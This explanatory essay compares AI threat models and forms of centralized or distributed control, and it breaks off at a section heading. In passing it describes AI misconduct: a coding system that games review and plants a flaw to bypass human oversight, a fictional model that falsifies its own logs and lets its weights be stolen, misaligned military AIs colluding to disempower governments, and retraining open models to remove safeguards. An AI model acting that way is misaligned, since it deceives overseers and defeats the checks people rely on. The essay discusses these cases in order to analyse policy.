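# Which AI threat models favor centralized control and which favor distributed control

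## Four threat models and three ways to centralize control

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who may build, release and supervise AI systems. Some people who expect the most capable systems to be dangerous want a few closely watched organizations to build them and tightly restrict access. Others who share that expectation want many organizations to build them and the public to have access.

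The split was visible in Washington in July 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists proposals that technology executives published within two weeks of one another. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese companies build powerful models for anyone to download. A day later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented broad access to very capable AI as protection against a future run by a handful of companies and governments. Two open letters from the same month, summarized in the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, disagreed along similar lines.

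Both men build AI for a living, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their disagreement over how to control it. Axios attributes the disagreement to competing theories of danger. If that is right, settling which dangers to fear would also settle how AI should be controlled.

### Four accounts of catastrophe

A threat model describes who or what could cause an AI catastrophe and by what steps. Four threat models dominate the debate over whether control of AI should be centralized or distributed.

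**Misalignment** means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes a programming system that is rewarded for every code change that goes live. It learns to get changes through rather than to write good code, and once it has wider permissions, it plants a flaw that lets it skip human review.

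**Misuse** means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a hacker uses a model to attack a power grid.

**Concentration of power** means a small group using AI to gain control that others can no longer check. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives the example of a government that uses AI systems against its political opponents. Unlike human officials, who might leak, blow the whistle or resign, the systems do none of these things.

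**Structural risk** is harm that arises from the situation actors are in, such as competition, even though no single actor intends it and no single system fails. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives a nuclear example. If AI lets a state track its rival's missile submarines, the rival can no longer be sure it could retaliate, and in a crisis even a purely defensive government feels pressure to strike early.

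Much of this vocabulary goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. In 2019 most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, the person who did wrong or the system that misbehaved. They proposed asking whether changing the behavior of one person or one system would lower the risk. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is structural.

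One of their examples is Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's machine vision, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

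Later writers kept misuse and structural risks as categories but divided accidents into types. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, distinguish misalignment, where the system in some sense knows that it is acting against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where it does not. They use "knows" loosely, to cover any case where the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training. A chatbot makes a mistake if it jokes about death with a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Shah and colleagues set aside mistakes because ordinary safety engineering handles them fairly well, and structural risks because a developer can seldom fix them alone.

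Concentration of power has no agreed place in these schemes. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, which doesn't cover a developer that uses its own model to seize control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists power concentration as a "systemic" risk, alongside mass unemployment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and has no separate section on concentration of power. Barak treats concentration of power as a separate family of bad outcomes. That seems the better choice for the question of control, because it is the fear people most often cite when they want control distributed.

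The boundaries between the four categories are not firm. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a category built on structural causes would have vague boundaries. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed the existing lists and found their categories "fairly subjective", while Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, would sort threats by the size of the actor instead. The four categories are still useful because people argue about control in roughly these terms.

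### What "centralized" can mean

Barak describes the dispute as an axis of "control vs. distribution", but this axis combines three choices that people can make separately.

**Openness** is how widely a model, its weights and the research behind it are available. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that turn an input into an output; anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a ladder with seven rungs:

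1. Outsiders cannot use the model at all (Google's Flamingo).
2. They can use it through an app (the image generator Midjourney).
3. They can send it requests from their own programs (Anthropic's Claude 4).
4. They can also adjust it to their needs through the developer's service (OpenAI's GPT-5).
5. They can download the weights and run the model on their own computers (DeepSeek's R1).
6. They can download the training data and code as well, under a license that restricts use (BLOOM).
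7. They can download everything and do as they like with it.

Models on the lowest four rungs are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's service, if at all. Models from the fifth rung up are usually called "open-weight", and anyone can download, run and modify them. The term "open source" is mostly inaccurate, because companies that publish weights tend to withhold the training code and data.

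Moving from the fourth rung to the fifth is the biggest step on the ladder because releasing a model's weights can't be undone. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, fix a flaw for everyone at once and cut off a user. After the weights are released, copies remain on private machines, determined users can remove the safeguards, and nobody has to install updates. The weights of a closed model can also be stolen, which would give the thief this kind of access but nobody else. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

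**The number of frontier developers**, meaning organizations that train models at or near the most capable level, can be none, one, a few or many. Some prominent people want none beyond a certain level of capability. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs...* (Nolan, 2025) reports that scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until it is reliably safe and controllable. "One" means that a single organization does all frontier development, either in a country or in the world. These two cases differ greatly, because a country that merges its AI companies into one project may still be racing a rival abroad. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which alone pushes the number toward "a few".

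**Oversight** is the power to inspect, restrict or stop AI development and use. One authority may hold all of it, several may each hold part (a regulator, a legislature, the courts, foreign inspectors), or nobody may hold any, so that developers answer only to themselves. A common rule, which is a limit that binds all developers however many there are, can come from a single authority or from a treaty among several.

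These choices can easily be made independently. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Any number of rival companies could still sell closed models under such a body, so development would stay distributed while oversight was centralized. A government could instead run one public project that publishes its weights, which would centralize development completely but let anyone use the resulting model.

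Published plans also mix these choices. Barak notes that people tend to think a pause in AI development requires concentrated control, and he was pleasantly surprised by "AI 2040 Plan A", a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project that includes total transparency of research and broad diffusion of AI. The word "distribution" is equally ambiguous. Much of what Barak defends as distribution is wide public access to monitored services such as ChatGPT, which are closed on the ladder above.

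Seven rungs, four numbers and three forms of oversight make 84 combinations. Some don't apply, since a world without frontier developers has no frontier models to release, but more than sixty remain. Calling an arrangement "centralized" therefore does little to identify which one it is.

### The usual mapping

With the choices separated, the common view of which threat favors which arrangement looks like this.

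| Threat model | Openness | Frontier developers | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Closed | Few, one or none | Strong and central |
| Misuse | Closed, with screened access | Any number, if each screens its users | Enough to make sure that all of them do |
| Concentration of power | Wide access, including open weights | Many | Divided |
| Structural risk | No settled answer | No settled answer | Rules that bind everyone |

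This is a hypothesis based on what people who hold each fear usually recommend. People who fear misaligned systems want few places where one could arise and somebody with the power to shut it down. Those who fear terrorists want to know who the users are. Those who fear a seizure of power don't want any group to have capabilities that everyone else lacks. The row for structural risk is emptier because its remedy is of a different kind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that many such risks can't be solved by one actor alone and call for collective norms and institutions, but they take no position on how many developers there should be or how open their models should be.

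The recommendations for misalignment and concentration of power conflict in every column, which causes most of the difficulty. Barak warns that interventions against one bad scenario can amplify another. The conflict between misalignment and misuse is harder to see, because both threats favor closed models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that AI which faithfully serves human goals creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since some humans have terrible goals. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk, though in principle others need not. If so, progress against misalignment would make screening users more important. The two threats would also favor closed models for different reasons, and a person could accept one and reject the other.

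### How to tell whether the mapping holds

The mapping holds in a cell of the table if the threat leads to the same choice under all plausible assumptions about everything else. For example, someone who fears misuse would have to favor closed models if they were safer whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and whether or not foreign companies publish models nearly as good. The mapping fails in a cell if the same threat supports opposite choices under different plausible assumptions.

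Showing that the mapping reflects priors, the beliefs people bring to the question, also requires showing that an advocate's other beliefs or interests predict which choice that advocate makes. Disagreement alone is not enough, since it could also come from mistakes.

That cell already looks doubtful. Barak takes cyberattacks seriously but expects AI to end up helping defenders more than attackers. He argues that when code costs almost nothing, a company no longer has to choose between fixing bugs and adding features, and a small business can afford virtual security staff around the clock. He therefore wants at least as much effort spent on equipping defenders as on blocking attackers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, holds that the offense-defense balance (whether wider access to a capability helps attackers or defenders more) generally favors attackers, and it counts this against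 open weights. Its example is a deadly pathogen: AI could speed up work on a vaccine, but many people would die before the vaccine was ready. The two disagree mostly about that balance. Some of the disagreement may only reflect the examples they chose, because Barak is much less sure about biology than about software.

Someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely and a power grab is likely will favor distributed control, as the mapping implies, so such cases are not evidence against it. A comparison of centralized and distributed control has to hold the threat fixed and ask which arrangement would prevent it.

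*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, shows how hard that can be to apply. It covers the usual threats of accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, but reaches fundamentally different conclusions about remedies because Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology and not as something humanlike. They argue that drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make things much worse. On misalignment, their position looks more like doubt about the threat than a rival remedy for it, so it counts for little here.

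On misuse, however, the Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accepts that society needs defenses. It rejects the usual one, nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The essay argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and it favors resilience, which distributes defenses across society. People concerned about the same threat can therefore favor opposite remedies, and their prior beliefs about what kind of thing AI is partly predict which one they choose.

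The mapping can also be made true by definition. If "misuse" means misuse in a world where open weights help attackers more than defenders, then the conclusion that misuse favors closed models only restates the definition. The offense-defense balance, the difficulty of alignment and the trustworthiness of governments therefore have to stay outside the threat models, as assumptions that can vary.

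With a mathematical model, a modeler can change one assumption at a time and see whether the preferred number of developers changes. Surveys and information about people's commercial interests can help test whether beliefs and interests predict recommendations. The answer may differ for each combination of threat model and way to centralize control. For example, structural risk might require a common rule but no limits on openness or the number of developers.

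## The argument from misalignment

The case for few frontier developers begins with the claim that a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that anyone who builds superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would threaten everyone on Earth. If they are right, one careless developer could endanger everyone even if all the others are careful.

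Being careful also takes time. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by AI Futures Project, three American companies are about a month apart. One, Elaris Labs, could make its model more efficient by letting it reason in a form that humans can't read, but misbehavior would then be harder to catch. Elaris sticks with readable reasoning and falls further behind. Another, NeuroMorph, finds evidence that its model has learned to hide its misbehavior. It raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9% and retrains the model. Because the leader is pulling away, NeuroMorph then puts the model to work internally without knowing whether the retraining succeeded.

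A developer with a secure lead could take time to test its systems for misalignment. How much time depends on who is in second place. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Merging the American companies would therefore extend the leader's margin from a few months at most to about six. That would help if alignment needs a few more months of careful testing, but it would make almost no difference if alignment needs decades, as Scher and colleagues think it may.

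The last, practical argument for centralization is that one site is easier to inspect, secure and stop than ten. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025), also from MIRI, opposes a national AI project but grants that one could apply safeguards centrally and that a later halt would be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate. The same reasoning gives people who fear misalignment a reason to keep weights closed, even if there were no terrorists to misuse them. A model that is harmless in itself may still help its users do AI research, and the more organizations can work at the frontier, the harder it is to get all of them to pause.

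### What the number of developers does to the risk

Suppose that each developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, independent of the others, and that one disaster is enough to ruin everyone. With three developers, the chance of at least one disaster is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). With ten, it is about 40%, so these assumptions strongly favor a single project.

Failures are correlated if they tend to happen together. If every developer uses the same training method, they may all fail or all succeed, depending on whether the method has a hidden flaw. If each developer has a 5% chance of failure and the failures are perfectly correlated, the overall risk is 5% whether there is one developer or ten, so closing nine of the ten companies would not reduce it.

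A more hopeful possibility is that aligned AI systems detect and contain a misaligned one, so disaster requires every developer to fail. With three developers, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.01%. A single project, with a 5% chance of disaster, is then by far the most dangerous arrangement.

| Assumption | One developer | Three developers | Ten developers |
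|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, one is enough | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| Perfectly correlated failures | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent failures, all must fail | 5% | 0.01% | One in ten trillion |

The same fear of misalignment, with the same 5%, can support one developer, many developers or indifference, depending on which row applies. Someone who says "misalignment is dangerous, so we need fewer developers" has assumed the top row applies without saying so.

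The one in ten trillion is a reason to be suspicious of the bottom row. Real AI companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their failures can't be fully independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven safety techniques and similarly notes that combining techniques adds no protection if they all fail under the same conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) extends the worry to users, since institutions that depend on shared models or infrastructure may all go wrong at once.

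A mixed case is more realistic than any row of the table. Suppose four of the five percentage points come from a flaw that all developers share, and the rest from each developer's own mistakes. Three developers then have a 7% chance of at least one failure and a 4% chance that all of them fail. Correlation therefore weakens both sides of the argument, because extra developers add less danger than in the top row but are also much less useful as checks on each other. Experiments can measure how alike different models' errors are, so this is one of the few parts of the dispute that evidence could settle.

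The table also holds each developer's risk fixed at 5%, which leaves out the argument about time. If competition among three developers doubled each one's risk to 10%, the chance of at least one failure would be 27% if failures were independent and 10% if they were perfectly correlated, compared with 5% for a single unhurried project. So someone who thinks all developers would fail together can still consistently favor a single project, provided it would actually go slower. Researchers use mathematical models of AI races to try to work out when competition has this effect.

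### How a single project could be worse

Concentrating AI development in one project creates a single point of failure. If the project's system is misaligned and its staff don't notice, nobody else has a comparable system that could help them detect the problem or resist it.

How safe a single project must be to match three competing developers depends on how the developers' failures combine. If each has a 5% chance of failure, failures are independent, and one is enough for disaster, the single project could have a 14% chance of disaster, nearly three times that of any one competitor, and be no worse than the three together. If failures are perfectly correlated, it has to match its competitors' 5%. If sound systems reliably contain bad ones, so that disaster requires all three developers to fail independently, it would have to be hundreds of times safer than a competitor. It therefore matters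 a good deal whether merging the developers would make the surviving one more careful or less.

In his April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret would be unsafe. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the first company to build one to hide it for months while using it to automate research. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them could leak information.

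Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, then concluded from calculations that it would not. He expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with much more guesswork, because no laws of physics predict what goals a neural network will acquire in training.

He used to believe the opposite, that openness would set off a race and somebody who cut corners would win it. He changed his mind because he came to think that the race was happening anyway and that China's government would find out what American companies were doing, no matter what those companies told the public. The Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If an AGI project went the same way, secrecy would shut out critics who might catch a mistake and barely slow the rivals it was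 aimed at.

This is a forecast by one well-informed person who says he isn't confident in it, and his estimate that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into safety is clearly a guess. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a small, hurried and self-interested group could miss misalignment that a system actively conceals.

The objection is more about openness than about the number of developers, though, because three companies can each keep secrets. Kokotajlo's remedy would leave that number unchanged. He wants companies to publish what their internal models can do, along with a "safety case" explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public. He also wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to models that companies still use only internally, though he would keep the weights away from terrorists.

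That position doesn't fit the usual mapping, which pairs misalignment with closed models. Fear of misalignment is a reason to keep model weights closed, but also a reason to open up the research, or at least the evidence about safety. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 post by a staff member at the AI evaluator METR, accepts that full transparency would mean forcing very powerful companies to give up their intellectual property and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. As a fallback, it proposes audits by third parties, who could see what the public can't.

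A single government project would still be an awkward place to try any of this, because a project that exists to get ahead of China has reasons to keep all its work secret. A company that sells its models, by contrast, eventually has to show them to customers.

Foreign governments may also respond to a national project by speeding up. Barnett and Scher expect other countries to see a Manhattan Project for AI as an attempt to build powerful weapons, which could push China to join the race in earnest or to threaten sabotage. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), the research organization Forethought considers it possible that the first AGI project would become a de facto world government. Countries outside the project might then steal its weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes to stop it.

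The case for a single project depends on a secure lead. If a merger added three months to the American lead but also made China move three months faster, the lead would be unchanged and fewer people would be checking the work. Forethought would offer excluded countries large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty, and would prefer several governments to run the project together. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively opposes merging Western developers, though mainly because of concentration of power.

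### Would AI systems check each other?

The strongest quantitative argument for having many AI developers depends on the assumption that aligned systems can contain a misaligned one. Cotra gives two reasons to doubt this assumption.

One is speed. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability, and every other company's systems might be useless as a defense against the leader's. In her example, Claude is the leading system, and society would have to rely on Claude itself for protection against it.

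The other is collusion. Cotra imagines that badly misaligned AI systems run both the American and the Chinese military. The systems might cooperate to disempower both governments even if they have different goals, much as two criminals can rob a bank together without agreeing on how to spend the money. This undermines many people's hope that rivalry between AI systems would protect humans even if none of the systems were on humanity's side.

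The similarity between systems that makes collusion likely weakens the case for many developers more than collusion itself does. Suppose three developers each have a 5% chance of failure, and any two misaligned systems could together overpower the sound one. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.7%. That is almost sixty times the 0.01% chance that all three fail, but still far better than the 5% of a single project. Collusion does much more damage if the systems share a flaw. In the mixed case above, where most of the risk is common to all developers, the chance that all three fail is 4%, and nearly all the benefit of having three is lost. Cotra expects developers to train these systems in broadly similar ways, which would make shared flaws more likely.

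The number of developers may also overstate the number of independent checks. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three best systems, and describes the result as basically ten minds. Ten minds with separate flaws would provide plenty of checks, but a million copies of one system are no better than a single copy at noticing a flaw they all share.

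Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for building AI from many limited services, disagrees about collusion. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can readily prevent it among superintelligent "oracles", systems that answer questions and don't act on their own, so he sees no obstacle to using them for safety work. He may well be right about oracles, since whoever poses the questions controls what each system sees and which answers it can compare. His argument is less reassuring about Cotra's example, in which systems run armies for months. Those systems would act on the world and interact with each other there, and no single experimenter would control both sides.

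The scenario about Elaris Labs includes both outcomes. The American government orders Elaris's model and the leading company's model to examine each other. Elaris's model becomes increasingly sure that its rival is misaligned, but the rival has already altered its own logs and accuses Elaris's model in return, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The president shuts the rival down anyway. By then it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, and the copy is working with China's leading model. AI Futures Project invented the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how likely either outcome is. But it identifies a weakness that the arithmetic leaves out, namely that a second AI system helps only if humans can tell which of the two is lying.

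### No developers instead of one

People often confuse two recommendations that both sound like centralization: merging frontier development into a single project, and having a central authority enforce a halt to it.

How much merging projects reduces the risk depends partly on how likely each one is to cause a disaster. If each project independently has a 5% chance, going from ten projects to one cuts the total risk from about 40% to 5%. Barnett and Scher, however, regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. If that means a 90% chance per project, going from three projects to one only cuts the risk from 99.9% to 90%. Someone who holds this view has little reason to work toward a merger, because the risk falls substantially only if nobody builds superintelligence soon.

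Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it. In the second, the US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide. In the third, "Light-Touch", private companies develop AI under little regulation, roughly as they do now. In the fourth, "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's projects. The ratings in this table are theirs, and the column for developers is based on their descriptions. "Bad lock-in" means a harmful order that nobody can undo, such as a stable global dictatorship.

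| Scenario | Frontier developers | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | None during the halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | One or a few in the US, plus foreign rivals | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Several companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Several, slowed by threats | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

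These ratings are the judgments of two people whose organization already favored a halt, and they aren't based on any calculation. The national project rates no better than Light-Touch on loss of control, even though misalignment is supposed to be the reason for having fewer developers. It rates better only on misuse, and it rates worse on war and lock-in. By these ratings, terrorism is a stronger argument for a single project than misalignment is.

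The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted shows what a halt would require. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. Nobody could train a new frontier model under the treaty's limit, but people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

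The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors would have no reason to look at it. A rule that at first covered a few data centers would therefore have to cover ever smaller machines, unless it also stopped the research. Kokotajlo wants the opposite policy on the openness of research, but out of the same fear.

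This oversight would be very strong, but no single government would control it. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to decide unanimously, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run on site. Signatories could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack their facility. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

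A national project might make a halt easier, since a government that had already merged its AI companies would have only one project to stop. But it could make a halt much harder if it convinced China that the United States was trying to win. MIRI's researchers allow for a single project, but only after development has stopped. Barnett and Scher mention an international laboratory like CERN, the European center for particle physics, that could develop AI slowly during a long moratorium. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the full list of conditions is an open problem.

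Fear of misalignment can also lead to a plan with many developers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models in data centers that both countries audit, under a capability limit that both raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s the companies would hold capability at the level of top human experts for about ten years and use those systems to work on alignment.

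Plan A would have AI systems from different companies and countries watch everything the others do and report anything suspicious to humans. It doesn't rely on that alone, since the data centers would also be physically secure, with connections so slow that smuggling out a model's weights would take decades. But the plan clearly assumes that rival systems would be of some use as checks, at least below superintelligence.

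Among people who fear misalignment, some recommend having no frontier developers, some recommend one, and some recommend many. They agree much more about oversight. MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want a common rule, with the United States and China inspecting each other. The usual mapping holds up far better for oversight than for the number of developers.

These two groups differ mostly in their guesses about how long alignment will take and how long an agreement can last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because five years might not be enough to solve alignment. Alexander worries that no agreement will last that long. He points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that a covert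 project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by then at about 50%. A halt of several decades would face the same political risks for much longer.

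## The argument from misuse

People who mainly fear terrorists and criminals care less about who builds a model than about who can use it. They favor closed models because a developer who publishes the weights loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor its use and keep its safeguards in place. The developer can still keep a little control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) explains that a developer can get websites to stop distributing the files, though users can still share copies directly. Companies that specialize in hosting models know which ones their customers run, and developers might arrange some monitoring with them, but this doesn't cover models run on private machines.

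Removing the safeguards can be easy. Some of a closed model's safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and someone running a model at home can leave them out. The rest come from training the model to refuse, and a little further training can undo that. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

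The argument from misuse concerns openness far more than the number of developers. Ten companies that screen their users carefully may be safer than one that publishes its model weights. For closed models, the number of developers matters mainly because a terrorist turned away by nine companies could still get help from a careless tenth. A common screening rule could fix that without shutting down any of them.

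### One release is enough

Having more developers does make it more likely that one of them will publish a dangerous model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze the general problem, in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each judges the step's value with some error. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether the step is taken, and that person has probably overestimated the benefits. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, something many other people could have done but hadn't.

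Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each developer sees this value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and publishes if its estimate is positive. A developer gets this wrong when its error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. If N developers make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

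1 − F(1)^N,

where F(1), about 0.84, is the chance that an error is below 1. With five developers this comes to 58%, and with ten to 82%. Nobody in the example is greedy or reckless.

Having fewer developers would help, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose three other remedies. First, the members of the group can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Second, if they can't talk, each can allow for the unilateralist's curse, much as a sensible auction bidder bids low because the winner has usually overestimated the prize. In a version of their model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of four agents should wait for an estimate above 1. With four developers and a true value of −1, this caution cuts the chance of release from 50% to about 9%. Third, the group can leave the decision to a law, an institution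 or a vote. An arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would also remove the bias toward acting, but few groups would accept it.

This table uses the same assumptions to show how much the decision rule matters. It adds the opposite case, in which somebody might wrongly block a release with a true value of +1.

| Who decides | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release doesn't |
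|---|---|---|
| A single developer | 16% | 16% |
| Any of five developers can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| Any of five can block | 0.01% | 58% |

Going from five developers to one cuts the chance of a harmful release from 58% to 16%. Keeping all five and letting a majority decide cuts it to 3%, because at least three developers would have to make the same mistake. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for central oversight of releases than for having fewer developers. Giving every developer a veto, however, blocks good releases as often as letting each decide alone permits bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution.

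These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all five developers trust the same flawed safety test, every figure in the table becomes 16%. A vote also works only if the losers obey it, and a Chinese company has little reason to obey a vote by American companies. The prospect of profit could also bias the estimates. If it raises every estimate by half a point, the chance that at least one of five developers publishes rises from 58% to 84%.

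The curse also doesn't establish whether a release is harmful. When a release is beneficial, having many developers who can act alone is an advantage. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice, because a good deal of progress began with people who defied the consensus. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. The concession is less reassuring to someone who fears a pandemic, since one sufficiently bad release could outweigh many good ones.

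### What a release adds

Whether a release is harmful depends on what attackers could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* uses "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to that from existing technology, including closed models. To estimate it, an analyst has to identify the attackers and their method, assess the danger they already pose and the defenses already in place, and only then look for evidence that open models increase the risk. The analyst should also assess how easily new defenses could counter the added risk, and state the remaining assumptions.

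Open models can explain how certain pathogens cause pandemics, for example, but that information is also on the internet, so the marginal risk from it alone may be close to zero. The marginal risk is higher for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models make them easy to produce and existing defenses are poor. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped at least one step. Those studies may still be right about the danger, but they are incomplete as evidence against openness.

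The answer also depends on the baseline. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. gpt-oss therefore added little to what people could already download, though it added a lot compared with a world without any such open models.

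A developer that considers only its own release can therefore conclude every time that it adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable. If each of twenty releases raises the risk by 5%, the final risk is more than two and a half times the original.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would scale precautions to how a model compares with the best closed models. Models ahead of the closed frontier would get the strictest testing, and models well behind it would get a simplified evaluation. This is a sensible way to use limited effort, but because the frontier keeps moving, a model a year behind it can still give an amateur enough help to make a weapon. The rule is safe only if closed frontier models are safe or defenses improve as fast as the models.

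Marginal risk also makes each developer's best choice depend on what the others do. Keeping a model closed protects nobody if a rival has already published an equally capable one, but if every developer has held back, the first to publish adds the full risk. A rule that binds all developers could therefore accomplish a great deal, even though closing models one company at a time may accomplish nothing.

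### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

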